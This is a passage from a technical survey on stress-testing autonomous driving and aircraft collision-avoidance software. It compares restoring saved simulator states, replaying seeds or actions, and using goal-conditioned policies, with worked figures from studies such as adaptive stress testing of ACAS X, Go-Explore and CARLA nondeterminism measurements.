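If a simulator has no save function, the tester can run it in a virtual machine, a complete computer emulated on a real one, and save the state of the whole virtual machine. This snapshot includes the random number generators, the driving software's memory and the lane-change model, so the tester doesn't need to know where each is stored. SUMO's developers recommended this method before their simulator could save states, and found that SUMO ran at nearly its normal speed in a virtual machine.

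The best evidence that restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can be fast enough for a search comes from fuzzing, which looks for software faults by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. *Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) tests network programs, which are hard to test because a fault may appear only after a long exchange of messages. Its snapshot contains the virtual machine's memory and the state of its emulated devices. To restore the snapshot, the system rewrites only the memory that has changed since it was taken. With small programs, it can reset the machine about 12,000 times a second.

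Nyx-Net also takes a second snapshot partway through a test, which resembles the return step in Go-Explore. Suppose an exchange has 120 messages and the tester wants to vary the last 20. Fifty tests from the start would process 6,000 messages. With a snapshot after message 100, the first 100 messages run once and each test processes only the last 20, for a total of 1,100. Schumilo and colleagues report that such snapshots raised the number of tests per second more than tenfold in some cases, especially for slow programs. Nyx-Net ran up to 300 times as many tests per second as AFLNet, an earlier tool that relies on handwritten clean-up scripts, but part of that gain came from replacing real network traffic with a faster emulation.

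Restoring also hid a fault in one of their experiments. On the medical-imaging software dcmtk, AFLNet caused a crash because it kept the same process running and small memory errors built up from one test to the next. Nyx-Net cleared these errors with every reset and found the crash only in some runs, until the researchers added a tool that detects memory errors directly. A search that restores state could similarly miss faults in a driving system that slowly fills its memory or lets its clock drift, so testers also need some long runs without restoration.

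A driving simulator may not reset this quickly. A reset takes longer when more memory has changed, and a program that draws a whole city changes far more memory than a small server. Driving simulators also tend to use graphics processors, which have their own memory. CRIU, a Linux tool that saves individual programs instead of a whole machine, needs plugins from the chip's vendor to save this memory, as CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* page explains. CRIU has no general solution for other hardware devices, because a device may hold state that only its maker knows how to read. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* page therefore lists programs that use such devices among those it cannot save.

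A snapshot also covers only the machine itself. According to its documentation, Firecracker, a program that runs lightweight virtual machines, does not guarantee that network connections survive a restore. The computer at the other end has kept running since the snapshot, and restoring the machine cannot undo messages it has already sent. This limitation matters even more for language-model agents that work with live services.

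Cloud companies also have a reason to make restored machines differ. They use snapshots to start many copies of a program quickly. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports restoring a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. But copies with identical random number generators could produce identical encryption keys. The paper therefore describes ways to make programs draw fresh randomness after a restore, and AWS, in its current documentation, tells developers to create unique values only after a copy has started. A tester who restores one snapshot twice on such a platform may get two different runs by design. A simulator that uses only its own seeded generator avoids this problem.

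### A ladder of access

A tester's options depend on the whole set-up, so a simulator with perfect checkpoints is of limited use if the control unit connected to it can only restart. Access ranges from full restoration to no reset at all.

| Level | What the tester can do | Example | How a search can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restoration | Load a saved state and get the same continuation from the same inputs | A Genesis World checkpoint, with the controller's memory saved separately | Load the state |
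| Partial restoration | Load part of the state | SUMO with default settings, CARLA's recorder | Load the state and check any failure it finds |
| Deterministic replay | Restart, repeat the inputs and get the same run | FMI components that cannot save states but always respond identically | Repeat the steps from the start |
| Initial reset only | Restart, but the same inputs may lead to a different run | A control unit on a test bench | Try to steer back, or sample whole runs |
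| No reset | Continue from the present state | A car in public traffic | Move the search to a copy, or wait for a similar situation |

Partial restoration is quicker than deterministic replay, which takes more steps but arrives at the true state, but it may produce a state that the system could never be in. If the set-up allows both, the tester can search with partial restores and then confirm each crash by repeating its full list of disturbances from the start. Some crashes will not recur, because the search built the route from segments that did not quite join, and the tester should count these as leads rather than failures.

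### How to test whether a restore is faithful

A save function's documentation may be incomplete, so testers should check the whole set-up themselves. The basic check is to restore a state twice, apply the same inputs each time and compare the traces, which are step-by-step records of what happened. It works better with an uninterrupted run for comparison:

1. Run the test to an interesting moment and save the state. Continue for a few hundred steps with a fixed list of disturbances, and record the positions, the sensor readings and the driving software's commands.
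2. Restore the state, apply the same disturbances and record a second trace.
3. Run a quite different scenario for a while, so that anything the restore fails to clear has a chance to change. Then restore again and record a third trace.

If all three traces match, the restore is faithful for that state and those inputs. If the two restored runs differ from each other, something outside the saved state affects them, such as a random number generator or a traffic manager that is still running.

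The restored runs may also match each other but differ from the original. This happens when the restore sets the same wrong value each time, for instance by emptying a sensor's buffer or returning a lane-change model to its default. A tester who compared only the two restored runs would miss this error.

The tester also needs to know how much runs vary without any restoring, and can find out by running the same test twice from the start. If the two runs differ, as they can in CARLA, a mismatch after a restore does not prove that the restore was faulty. The tester then has to compare many restored runs with many replayed ones, for example by checking whether both end in a crash about equally often.

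Exact equality is the right standard only where the simulator guarantees it. Genesis World guarantees it for full checkpoints, but a light snapshot saved to a file and loaded back is accurate only to about seven significant digits. Because small differences can grow quickly, the tester should compare the first steps closely and the later ones by their main events, such as whether the car brakes and whether it hits anyone.

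A saved state can pass one check and still be incomplete, because a missing value affects the trace only when something uses it. For example, a check would not detect SUMO's missing lane-change information on a stretch of road where no vehicle changes lanes. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check on states from many cells, especially the states from which the search found crashes.

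## Can replaying recorded actions or random seeds replace restoring?

A tester who cannot load a saved state can still return to it by replay if the system responds the same way every time. Researchers stress-testing an aircraft warning system have used replay successfully, but the driving simulator CARLA often fails to repeat a run.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Much of the work on replay in failure searches belongs to adaptive stress testing (AST), in which a solver chooses disturbances for a simulated system and looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why the search should look for likely failures. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid that crash. Developers learn more from a crash that needs only slightly unusual conditions.

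The solver looks for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s, according to a model of ordinary conditions. (For continuous disturbances it is a probability density.) Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward that a learning algorithm can collect step by step:

- While the run continues, each step earns log p(x | s).
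- A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends safely earns −d, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest that two aircraft came to each other.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Suppose one crash needs five disturbances that each have a 1 in 100 chance, another needs only three, and all other steps are equally likely in both. The logarithms of these chances add up to −23.0 for the first crash and −13.8 for the second, so the second scores higher. The bonus has to be large, because otherwise an uneventful run of likely disturbances would score higher than a crash. The miss distance helps before the solver has found any failure, since it shows which of two safe runs came closer to one.

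### Random seeds in place of a hidden state

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program that keeps hidden memory between calls, so the researchers could not read or save the full state.

They used random seeds instead. A seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. Their "seed-action simulator" has three commands: return to a fixed initial state, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, the simulator gives the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

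If all the randomness comes from the seeds, a list of seeds determines the state. For example, if the seeds 17, 4 and 92 led to a near miss, the search can return to it by resetting the simulator and entering the same seeds in the same order. The search can identify each state by its list of seeds, without access to the state itself. This also helps with large simulators whose many parts each keep their own memory, because the tester does not have to collect the contents of those memories.

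The search itself is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of choices and tries out each branch with random continuations. Each iteration runs one complete simulation:

1. It starts from the initial state and follows the tree. At each node it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward after that seed, N counts the visits to the node, n counts the uses of the seed there, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds that it has rarely tried.
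2. It adds a new seed at a node only if the node has fewer than kN^α seeds. With the values that Lee and colleagues used (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 177 after 1,000. Without a limit, the search would keep trying new seeds and never revisit a branch often enough to judge it.
3. When it leaves the tree, it adds one node and continues with random seeds until the run ends.
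4. It updates the averages along the route, and keeps the list of seeds if the total reward is the best so far.

Random seeds generate disturbances from the model of ordinary conditions, so the continuations are realistic. But neighboring seeds need not produce similar behavior. Seed 17 may make a pilot climb gently and seed 18 may make the same pilot dive, so the search canntry a slightly steeper version of a promising climb by changing the seed slightly. It can only keep the seeds that worked and draw others at random.

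Every iteration runs from start to finish, so the number of simulated steps is the number of iterations times the average length of a run. Restoring would skip only the part of each run that lies inside the tree. In the aircraft tests, a run had at most 50 steps, so replaying took little computation.

### Near collisions between aircraft

For the main test, Lee and colleagues drew 100 encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of US radar data, with starting positions likely to lead to trouble. The solver controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. With 2,000 runs per encounter, it found near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, it found them in 25 of 100 encounters.

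These shares are not failure rates, and the search may have missed failures in the other encounters. The comparison with ordinary random simulation is more informative. On the two-aircraft encounters, tree search found more near collisions as computing time increased, while random simulation found none in the same amount of time.

The failures also made sense to experts. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first alert. One aircraft was above the other when it was told to climb, but below it by the time the pilot obeyed. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate as they approached one another. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the search had found a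 real fault rather than a simulation error.

A tester can run the same list of seeds on two different systems, but cannot directly do this with a saved state, because it contains one system's memory, which the other cannot use. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, by feeding the same seeds to two simulators and rewarding the solver when only one of them failed. The disturbances in the two simulations are the same until the systems start to behave differently. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 10 starting situations that led to near collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A second search for the opposite result found 22.

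*Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) applies the method to planning stress tests for computer chips. Each seed selects a voltage, current, temperature and duration, and the search looks for a sequence that wears the chip enough to measure its ageing without destroying it. The share of successful plans rose from 20% in the first 500 iterations to more than 54% in the last 500. The work was done entirely in simulation. A real chip cannot return to its unworn state, so a tester could not replay the sequence on it.

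### The crosswalk experiment

When a tester cannot base rewards on miss distance, the remaining rewards can lead a solver away from failures, because a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances and the reward for each step favours likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tested whether Go-Explore could find failures despite this problem.

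In the simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. A simple driver model controls the car, using noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. At every step, the solver sets the two horizontal components of the pedestrian's acceleration, of the position noise and of the velocity noise, for six numbers in total. The reward penalises each disturbance more the further it is from the expected one, relative to normal variation.

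Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore so that it needs no access to the simulator's state. The original algorithm forms cells from what is on the screen. Theirs forms them from the step number t and the latest disturbance a, rounded to a coarse value ã:

cell = hash([t, ã])

A hash function turns its input into a short label, so all moments at step 30 that follow a similar disturbance share a cell, whatever happened before. The search returns to a cell by repeating the disturbances that led there. It favours rarely used cells and those with a high estimated value, which it calculates from the rewards on the routes beyond them.

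They compared this version with Monte Carlo tree search and with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The three scenarios differed as follows:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward includes the miss distance | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's distance from the middle of the car's lane at the start | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Steps in a run | 50 | 50 | 100 |
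| Length of a step | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.05 s |
| Go-Explore | Least likely failure | Less likely failure | Found failures |
| Tree search | In between | Most likely failure | Found none |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Most likely failure | Found none | Found none |

In the easy scenario, average disturbances lead to a collision and the miss distance guides the search toward one, so the neural network did best. It found no failures without that guidance. Tree search beat Go-Explore in the medium scenario, but only Go-Explore found failures in the hard one. A further training phase, the backward algorithm, then found a more likely version of every failure from the searches.

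The medium and hard scenarios cover the same five seconds on the same street, but the hard one has twice as many steps, so the solver has to choose 600 numbers instead of 300. Shorter steps probably also weaken random exploration, because random pushes that change twice as often cancel out more and move the pedestrian less far from the expected path. Tree search failed when only the time step changed, which suggests that the advantage of going back to earlier states grows with the number of steps, as it did in Atari games. However, the evidence comes from one crosswalk and a simple driver model, and a method that found nothing in 100 iterations might have succeeded with more.

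### What the black-box index can miss

The index doesn't record where the car and the pedestrian are. Suppose the pedestrian speeds up slightly at step 30 in two runs, but is already in front of the car in the first run and still on the kerb in the second. Both moments go into the same cell, and the archive keeps only one. Because both routes are 30 steps long, it keeps the one with the better score. Before a failure, the score mostly reflects how likely the disturbances were, so the archive may well keep the moment when the pedestrian is still on the kerb.

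The opposite error can also occur, where the archive stores almost the same situation twice because two runs reached it after different final disturbances.

The rounding determines how often situations merge. If each of the six numbers has three possible values, there are 3⁶ = 729 cells per step, or 72,900 over 100 steps. With finer rounding, nearly every disturbance gets its own cell, so situations rarely merge. But the archive then no longer groups similar situations, and the method becomes a random tree search that prefers some branches to others. Lee and colleagues' lists of seeds are an extreme case, because two different lists never share a node even if they lead to the same situation.

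A tester who can observe some of the state, such as the positions of the road users, can use it to form better cells and still return by replay. When a simulator cannot load states, the tester has to return without access to the state but does not have to form cells without it.

### Did the replayed steps count?

Replay takes simulated steps, so a fair comparison has to count them. Koren and Kochenderfer gave each method 100 iterations with a batch size of 500, but they do not say whether the steps used to return to an earlier state count towards a batch.

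Judging by the group's published software, the experiment may have had no replayed steps to count. According to AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.go_explore_ast_env*, the Go-Explore environment stores a copy of the simulator's state with each cell and returns to the cell by loading that copy. The step counter then continues from the cell's position in the run. If the experiment used this code, it tested restoring, although the design also allowed replay. In a deterministic simulator, both methods reach the same state, so replay would have found the same failures and only the amount of computation would have differed.

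In the hard scenario, returning to step t by replay takes t steps and leaves at most 100 − t for exploring. If the search picked all time steps equally often and each run continued to the end, replay would about double the total number of steps. A preference for late cells would raise the total further, since returning to step 90 leaves at most 10 steps for exploring. A fair comparison may therefore have required giving the other two methods twice as many steps, and the experiment does not show whether that would have been enough.

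The budget for tree search is also uncertain, but in the other direction. According to AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.mcts module*, the number of simulator calls is roughly the number of iterations times the square of the longest path length, so 100 iterations of 100 steps would take about a million calls. If the experiment counted iterations this way, tree search used far more simulation than Go-Explore and still found nothing in the hard scenario.

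### Do driving simulators repeat themselves?

All of these searches assume that the same inputs produce the same run. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) checked this assumption for CARLA, which runs on a commercial game engine. Game engines are designed mainly for speed, and players do not mind if a repeated move has a slightly different result.

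Chance and colleagues staged six short scenes at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times at various levels of computer load. The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed paths and there was no driving software, so any variation came from the simulation. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any moment. They accepted a deviation of up to 1 cm.

| Scene | All runs | Load of at most 75%, before any collision |
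|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The largest deviations came after collisions. They also spread to a car that had not been involved, whose path began to vary about five seconds later. This matters little to a search that stops at the first crash, but a tester looking for pile-ups could not rely on replay.

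Deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who checked 100 runs would have only a 26% chance of seeing a deviation that large.

These vehicles followed closely spaced waypoints, which pull a car back to its path after a small deviation. Driving software that reacts to what it sees can instead amplify the deviation. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026) tested CARLA with such software, a neural network called TransFuser++, on 220 short routes that each contain one dangerous event. They also tested a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, with a small neural network as the driver.

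The first measure compares the complete records of two runs. At each step, it scores the similarity of the sensor readings and of the driving commands between 0 and 1, then multiplies all the scores so far. The average product fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds in CARLA, but was still 95.4% after 120 seconds in MetaDrive.

The CARLA figure looks worse than it is because it is the product of many scores. At 20 steps a second with two scores per step, 12 seconds contain 480 scores, so an average score of about 99.5% is enough to bring the product down to 10%. The runs clearly differed, but they may have looked much alike at most moments.

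Whether the outcome changes matters more to a tester. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each scenario ten times and counted the violations of each safety requirement. In CARLA, the counts varied in 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those 96 had three or more different results. In MetaDrive, they varied in 3 of 1,000. This is not a fair comparison of the simulators because the drivers and scenarios also differed.

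A count can vary because a car crashes in some runs and not in others, or because it hits another car once in some runs and twice in others. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the test. In other runs it stayed behind until the cut-in, and the tested car recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

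The driving software can add variation that fixing the simulator's random seed would not remove. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs with identical settings that differed even when the simulated sensors had no noise. The programs exchanged messages without waiting for one another, so variations in computing time changed the result. The motion controller also used a solver that did not always return the same answer.

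### Where runs diverge, and what helps

Osikowicz and colleagues looked for the first difference between repeated runs. In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which cover a tenth of a second. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 diverged, 58 of them at the first or second observation. The researchers conclude that most of the divergence begins when the simulator sets up the scenario.

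This is particularly bad for replay, which repeats the set-up every time the tester returns to an earlier state, whereas loading a saved state skips it. As a compromise, a tester who can take a single snapshot of the whole machine just after the set-up could start every replay from there. But the first difference may hide later ones, and if CARLA also varies during the run, an identical start would only delay the divergence.

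To reduce the variation, Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed time step, fixed random seeds, the same software versions, and CARLA's synchronous mode, which makes the simulator wait for external controllers. Together with the limit on computer load and a stop at the first collision, these measures kept every deviation in their scenes under 1 cm. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at high load but did not eliminate it, and tying the simulator to one processor core gave an improvement of only about 2%. The game engine's determinism settings made no significant difference.

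The limit on load slows a large search, which would normally run as many simulations as its computers can handle. If a quarter of the capacity has to stay idle, the same number of steps takes a third more machine time.

Osikowicz and colleagues advise testers to measure how much results vary between runs of the same scenario before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and 10 runs of each. At five minutes a run, this takes at least 25 hours. If results vary, testers should ideally run every scenario several times and compare the results statistically.

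Shortening the recorded inputs also helps. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a lift control system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, all of which can respond differently to the same test. Its method takes an input that caused a failure, removes parts of it, reruns the rest and keeps the shorter version if the same kind of failure still occurs often enough. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added chance variation without contributing to the failure. A replay-based archive may benefit in the same way, since a shorter route gives a run fewer opportunities to diverge. Go-Explore already prefers the shorter of two equally good routes.

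### The cost of unreliable returns

The five-stage driving example from the beginning shows how quickly the number of steps grows when returns are unreliable. Each stage lasts 100 steps, and random disturbances pass it once in 100 tries. The search needed 50,000 steps with restoring and 150,000 with perfect replay.

Now suppose that a replay repeats each passed stage only half the time, independently of the others, and that the tester discovers a failed return only at the end of the recorded route. If q is the chance of repeating one stage, a return across k − 1 stages succeeds with probability q^(k−1), so it takes 1/q^(k−1) attempts on average. The search has to arrive 100 times and explore for 100 steps each time. Stage k therefore takes

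100 × [100(k − 1)/q^(k−1) + 100] steps.

| Stage the search is trying to pass | Share of returns that succeed | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No return needed | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 90,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 650,000 |
| All stages | | 1,030,000 |

The total of 1.03 million steps is about 20 times as many as restoring needs, or almost 29 hours of simulated driving instead of 83 minutes. It is still only about a millionth of the 10¹² steps needed by a search that keeps nothing. When a failure has only a few stages, even an inefficient way of returning to earlier states is far better than having none.

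If replay has a fixed chance of failing at each stage, the extra steps it needs grow exponentially with the number of stages. When replay repeats each stage 90% of the time, five stages take about 188,000 steps, not much more than with perfect replay. Fifty stages take about 700 million steps, which is 1,400 times as many as restoring takes, compared with about 25 times for perfect replay.

The tester can save steps by detecting failed returns early. If the search compares each replay with the record and abandons the replay at the end of the first stage that does not match, the five-stage total falls to 570,000 steps. If it never checks and explores from wherever it ends up, the total rises to 1.29 million. Koren and Kochenderfer's index cannot detect a failed return, because it uses only the step number and the disturbance, which are the same whether or not the return succeeded. In a simulator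 that varies between runs, the archive would fill with discoveries whose recorded routes lead somewhere else. A tester can guard against this by storing a few observations with each route, such as the miss distance at regular intervals.

The comparison should allow some differences. Every CARLA scenario diverged between runs, so a search that required an exact match would reject nearly every return. Yet 124 of the 220 scenarios had the same violations in all ten runs. A return is good enough if it recreates the danger, for example if the pedestrian is hidden behind the van and the car is moving at about the same speed as before.

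The assumption that each stage fails independently may also be too pessimistic. If success depends only on the set-up, a replay goes right or wrong from the start, however long the route is. With a 50% chance of a good start, the five-stage search takes 250,000 steps, and the number of extra steps no longer grows exponentially with the number of stages. A tester can find out which case applies by replaying short and long routes many times and checking whether the return success rate falls with length.

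Unreliable replay also makes it harder to confirm a crash once the search has found it. If each of the five stages repeats half the time, the whole route reproduces the crash in only one replay in 32, on average. A tester who replayed it ten times would have a 27% chance of seeing the crash again, and would need 95 replays for a 95% chance. A crash that does not recur in a handful of replays may therefore still be a real failure of the simulated system, and the tester should report how often it recurred along with the recorded inputs.

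## Can a trained policy bring the system back instead?

A trained policy can bring a video game back to an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that returns to archived cells with a goal-conditioned policy instead of loading saved states, and it scored far above earlier algorithms on two of the hardest Atari games. Going back is harder in a search for safety failures, and nobody appears to have tried such a policy as the return step there.

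Unlike a replay, a policy can adapt while returning the system to an earlier state. If a pedestrian reaches the kerb half a second late, a replay sends the next recorded disturbance anyway, while a policy can hold the other traffic back until the pedestrian arrives.

### Following a trail of cells

The obvious design gives the policy a distant cell as its goal and rewards it on arrival. Ecoffet and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and it did not perform well. Their final policy follows the archived route to the cell instead, aiming at one nearby cell after another. An episode runs as follows:

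1. The algorithm picks a goal cell, giving each cell the weight 1/(0.5C + 1), where C is the number of steps that agents have spent in it. It looks up the archived route to that cell and merges consecutive repeats, so a pause on the original route does not count.
2. The policy receives the latest game frames and the next cell on the route, and chooses actions.
3. If the agent reaches that cell or any of the nine after it, the policy earns a reward of 1. Its next target is the cell after the one it reached, so this ten-cell window allows shortcuts.
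4. At the last cell, the policy earns a reward of 3 and the agent starts to explore.
5. The agent explores either with random actions or by giving the policy new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive.
6. The archive takes in every new cell, including those that the agent found on the way back.

The first success at a difficult obstacle is usually luck, and another may not come for a long time. The algorithm therefore adds self-imitation, in which one in every 16 parallel agents goes through the stored record of an archived route instead of playing. The policy learns from the recorded actions that turned out better than it had predicted. This step uses only recorded data, so it works even if the game never repeats itself exactly.

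A policy can also get stuck by choosing the same few actions over and over. If the agent takes longer to reach the next cell than the archived route did, the algorithm makes its choices more random. It divides the policy's raw scores for the actions by

e = 1 + (0.01 × steps overdue)²

before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the policy prefers one action to another by 100 to 1. When the agent is 100 steps late, e is 2 and the preference falls to 10 to 1. At 300 steps late, e is 10 and the preference is only about 1.6 to 1. The extra randomness appears only where the agent is stuck, so it does not derail the rest of the journey. If the agent still has not reached the cell after 1,000 overdue steps, the episode ends.

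### How it compares with restoring

Both versions of Go-Explore in the table used hand-made cells.

| | Return by policy | Return by restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Montezuma's Revenge | 97,728 | 1,731,645 |
| Score on Pitfall | 20,093 | 102,571 |
| Frames for Montezuma's Revenge | 12 billion | 10 exploration runs of 1 billion each, then 10 billion of training |
| Frames for Pitfall | 10 billion | 10 exploration runs of 1 billion each, then 15 billion of training |

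The restoring version scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall, but the two versions differed in other ways too, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of restoring. The restoring version used about twice as many frames in total, and its final policy came from a separate training phase that the other version did not have. It also had smaller cells. On Montezuma's Revenge, it had extra rules that favoured cells on later levels and cells with more keys, and it could play on after losing a life. The policy-based version had to stop at the first death because of a bug in the game software, and its scores were still rising when training ended.

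The policy also helped with exploration. Each time an agent reached its goal cell, the algorithm chose at random whether to explore from there using random actions or the policy, so both methods started from comparable situations. They did equally well at the start of training, but over the whole run the policy found about four times as many new cells as random actions did in both games, because it could reuse skills such as jumping over an obstacle.

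Agents also found new cells on the way back, about twice as many as they found by taking random actions after arriving. An exact replay finds nothing new on the way because it passes only through states the search already knows. In a driving test, a return that differs slightly from the recorded route might similarly reveal another near miss.

### Following a route against repeating its actions

*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method, developed independently. The policy receives a sequence of states from the archived route, and an attention mechanism picks out the currently relevant part. The policy earns a reward of 0.1 for each state it reaches in roughly the right order. After 3.2 billion frames, it scored 22,616 on Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 on Pitfall. A standard learning agent with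 a bonus for rarely visited states scored 12,338 and 0 after the same number of frames.

Ecoffet and colleagues calculate that their own policy was ahead by about 18,000 and 6,000 points at that stage. They expect much of the difference to come from rising randomness and exploring with the policy, but they did not remove either feature to test this.

For testers, Guo and colleagues' more important comparison is with a version that keeps the same kind of archive but repeats the recorded actions instead of using a policy to follow the route. On the Atari games, where the game sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one, this version could not get past dangerous obstacles and scored poorly. It also struggled in a small maze where each episode began at a random place, while the policy learned to collect almost the highest possible reward. This is direct evidence that a policy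 can work when variation makes replay fail.

When starting positions varied widely, Guo and colleagues picked an archived route whose start resembled the current one. A tester whose equipment restarts slightly differently each time could do the same. Mazes whose layout changed between episodes were a bigger problem, because a route through one maze may not exist in another. For these, the researchers trained a two-level policy, in which one part proposes intermediate goals and the other moves towards them. It could solve some mazes it had not been trained on. In a driving test, the equivalent would be to recreate a near miss at a different junction.

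### Why distant goals remain hard

Later research supports the decision to aim at nearby cells. Park, Frans and colleagues (*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, 2025) trained policies for simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included rearranging eight cubes and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this.

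Park and colleagues mainly blame the length of the tasks. Many of these methods estimate the value of a state from their own estimate for the next state, so errors build up along the route. In a simple test where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, performance fell more slowly as the task got longer if the method updated its estimates over 64 steps at a time instead of one. Methods that shortened the problem in this way, or by using intermediate goals, also did better on the robot tasks.

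Training on distant goals can even make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones, according to Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They tested each policy with a perfect planner that always gave it a nearby goal, so the tests were equally hard for all the policies. Policies trained by imitation got much worse as their training goals became more distant, while those trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

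The reason is that a distant goal carries little information about the next action. A robot can move three cubes to their places in six orders, so the final arrangement does not show which cube to move first. A policy trained on many such goals learns to rely less on the goal, even when the goal is close. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by first training a policy on nearby goals only. They then train the full policy to respond to changes in the current state as the short-range policy does.

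This raised the success rate on three-cube tasks from 4% to 30%. When a robot had to move just one cube with two others present, success rose from 18% to 74%, which suggests that irrelevant objects, which are common on a busy street, interfere with ordinary policies. Even with the improvement, the policy succeeded in 87% of attempts with a four-legged robot and 39% with a humanoid in a giant maze, and in 3% of attempts on four-cube tasks. A tester therefore cannot assume that a policy will reach whatever distant state a test requires.

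A search with an archive has an advantage here, because it already holds a route of nearby cells. It needs a planner only if a run strays too far from that route. A common approach is to choose a midpoint g′ between the current state s and the goal g that makes the longer of the two legs as short as possible, by minimising

max{d(s, g′), d(g′, g)}

where d measures how hard one state is to reach from another. As *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, half of a very long journey may still be too long. Its method therefore keeps refining the target until the policy can reach it from where it is.

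### Which cell should the policy aim for?

Go-Explore favours rarely visited cells, whether or not the policy can get to them. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, choose goals by what will happen when the policy tries to reach them. Their method, PEG, looks for the goal g that maximises

E[V(s_T)]

where s_T is the state in which the policy actually ends up when told to go to g, and V is the amount of novelty that exploration from there should produce. PEG estimates this by running the current policy in a learned model of the environment. The best command may be a place that the policy will never reach. In one maze, PEG sometimes set goals inside a wall because they drew the robot in a useful direction.

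Halfway through training in that maze, a four-legged robot using PEG had visited the farthest area about 68,000 times. With the next best method, which sets the rarest states seen so far as goals, the robot had visited it about 3,000 times. That method did set a few goals in the farthest area, but its policy was poor at getting there. When a robot arm had to stack three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time and the other methods almost never did.

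Badly chosen goals can be worse than none. With a two-legged walking robot, an agent that explored from the start of every episode sometimes did better than two agents that first tried to reach a goal.

A tester could adapt PEG by replacing novelty with the estimated chance of a failure. The search would then choose the goal that would probably take the policy to the most dangerous state. But the learned model would have to predict how the tested car responds, and it would probably be least accurate in the rare situations that matter most. Hu and colleagues tested PEG in environments where only the starting state varied, so their results do not show how well it works when later events are also random.

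### A goal-conditioned search for crashes

*GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) uses a goal-conditioned policy to find crashes of a fixed driving system. Its goals describe a whole scenario instead of a state to return to. A typical goal is for the distance between the tested car and another vehicle to reach zero without the other vehicle ever accelerating or braking harder than 8 m/s² or steering by more than 0.7 radians. When the other vehicle cuts in, the goal also limits the angle between the two at collision, so that the other vehicle cannot simply ram the tested car.

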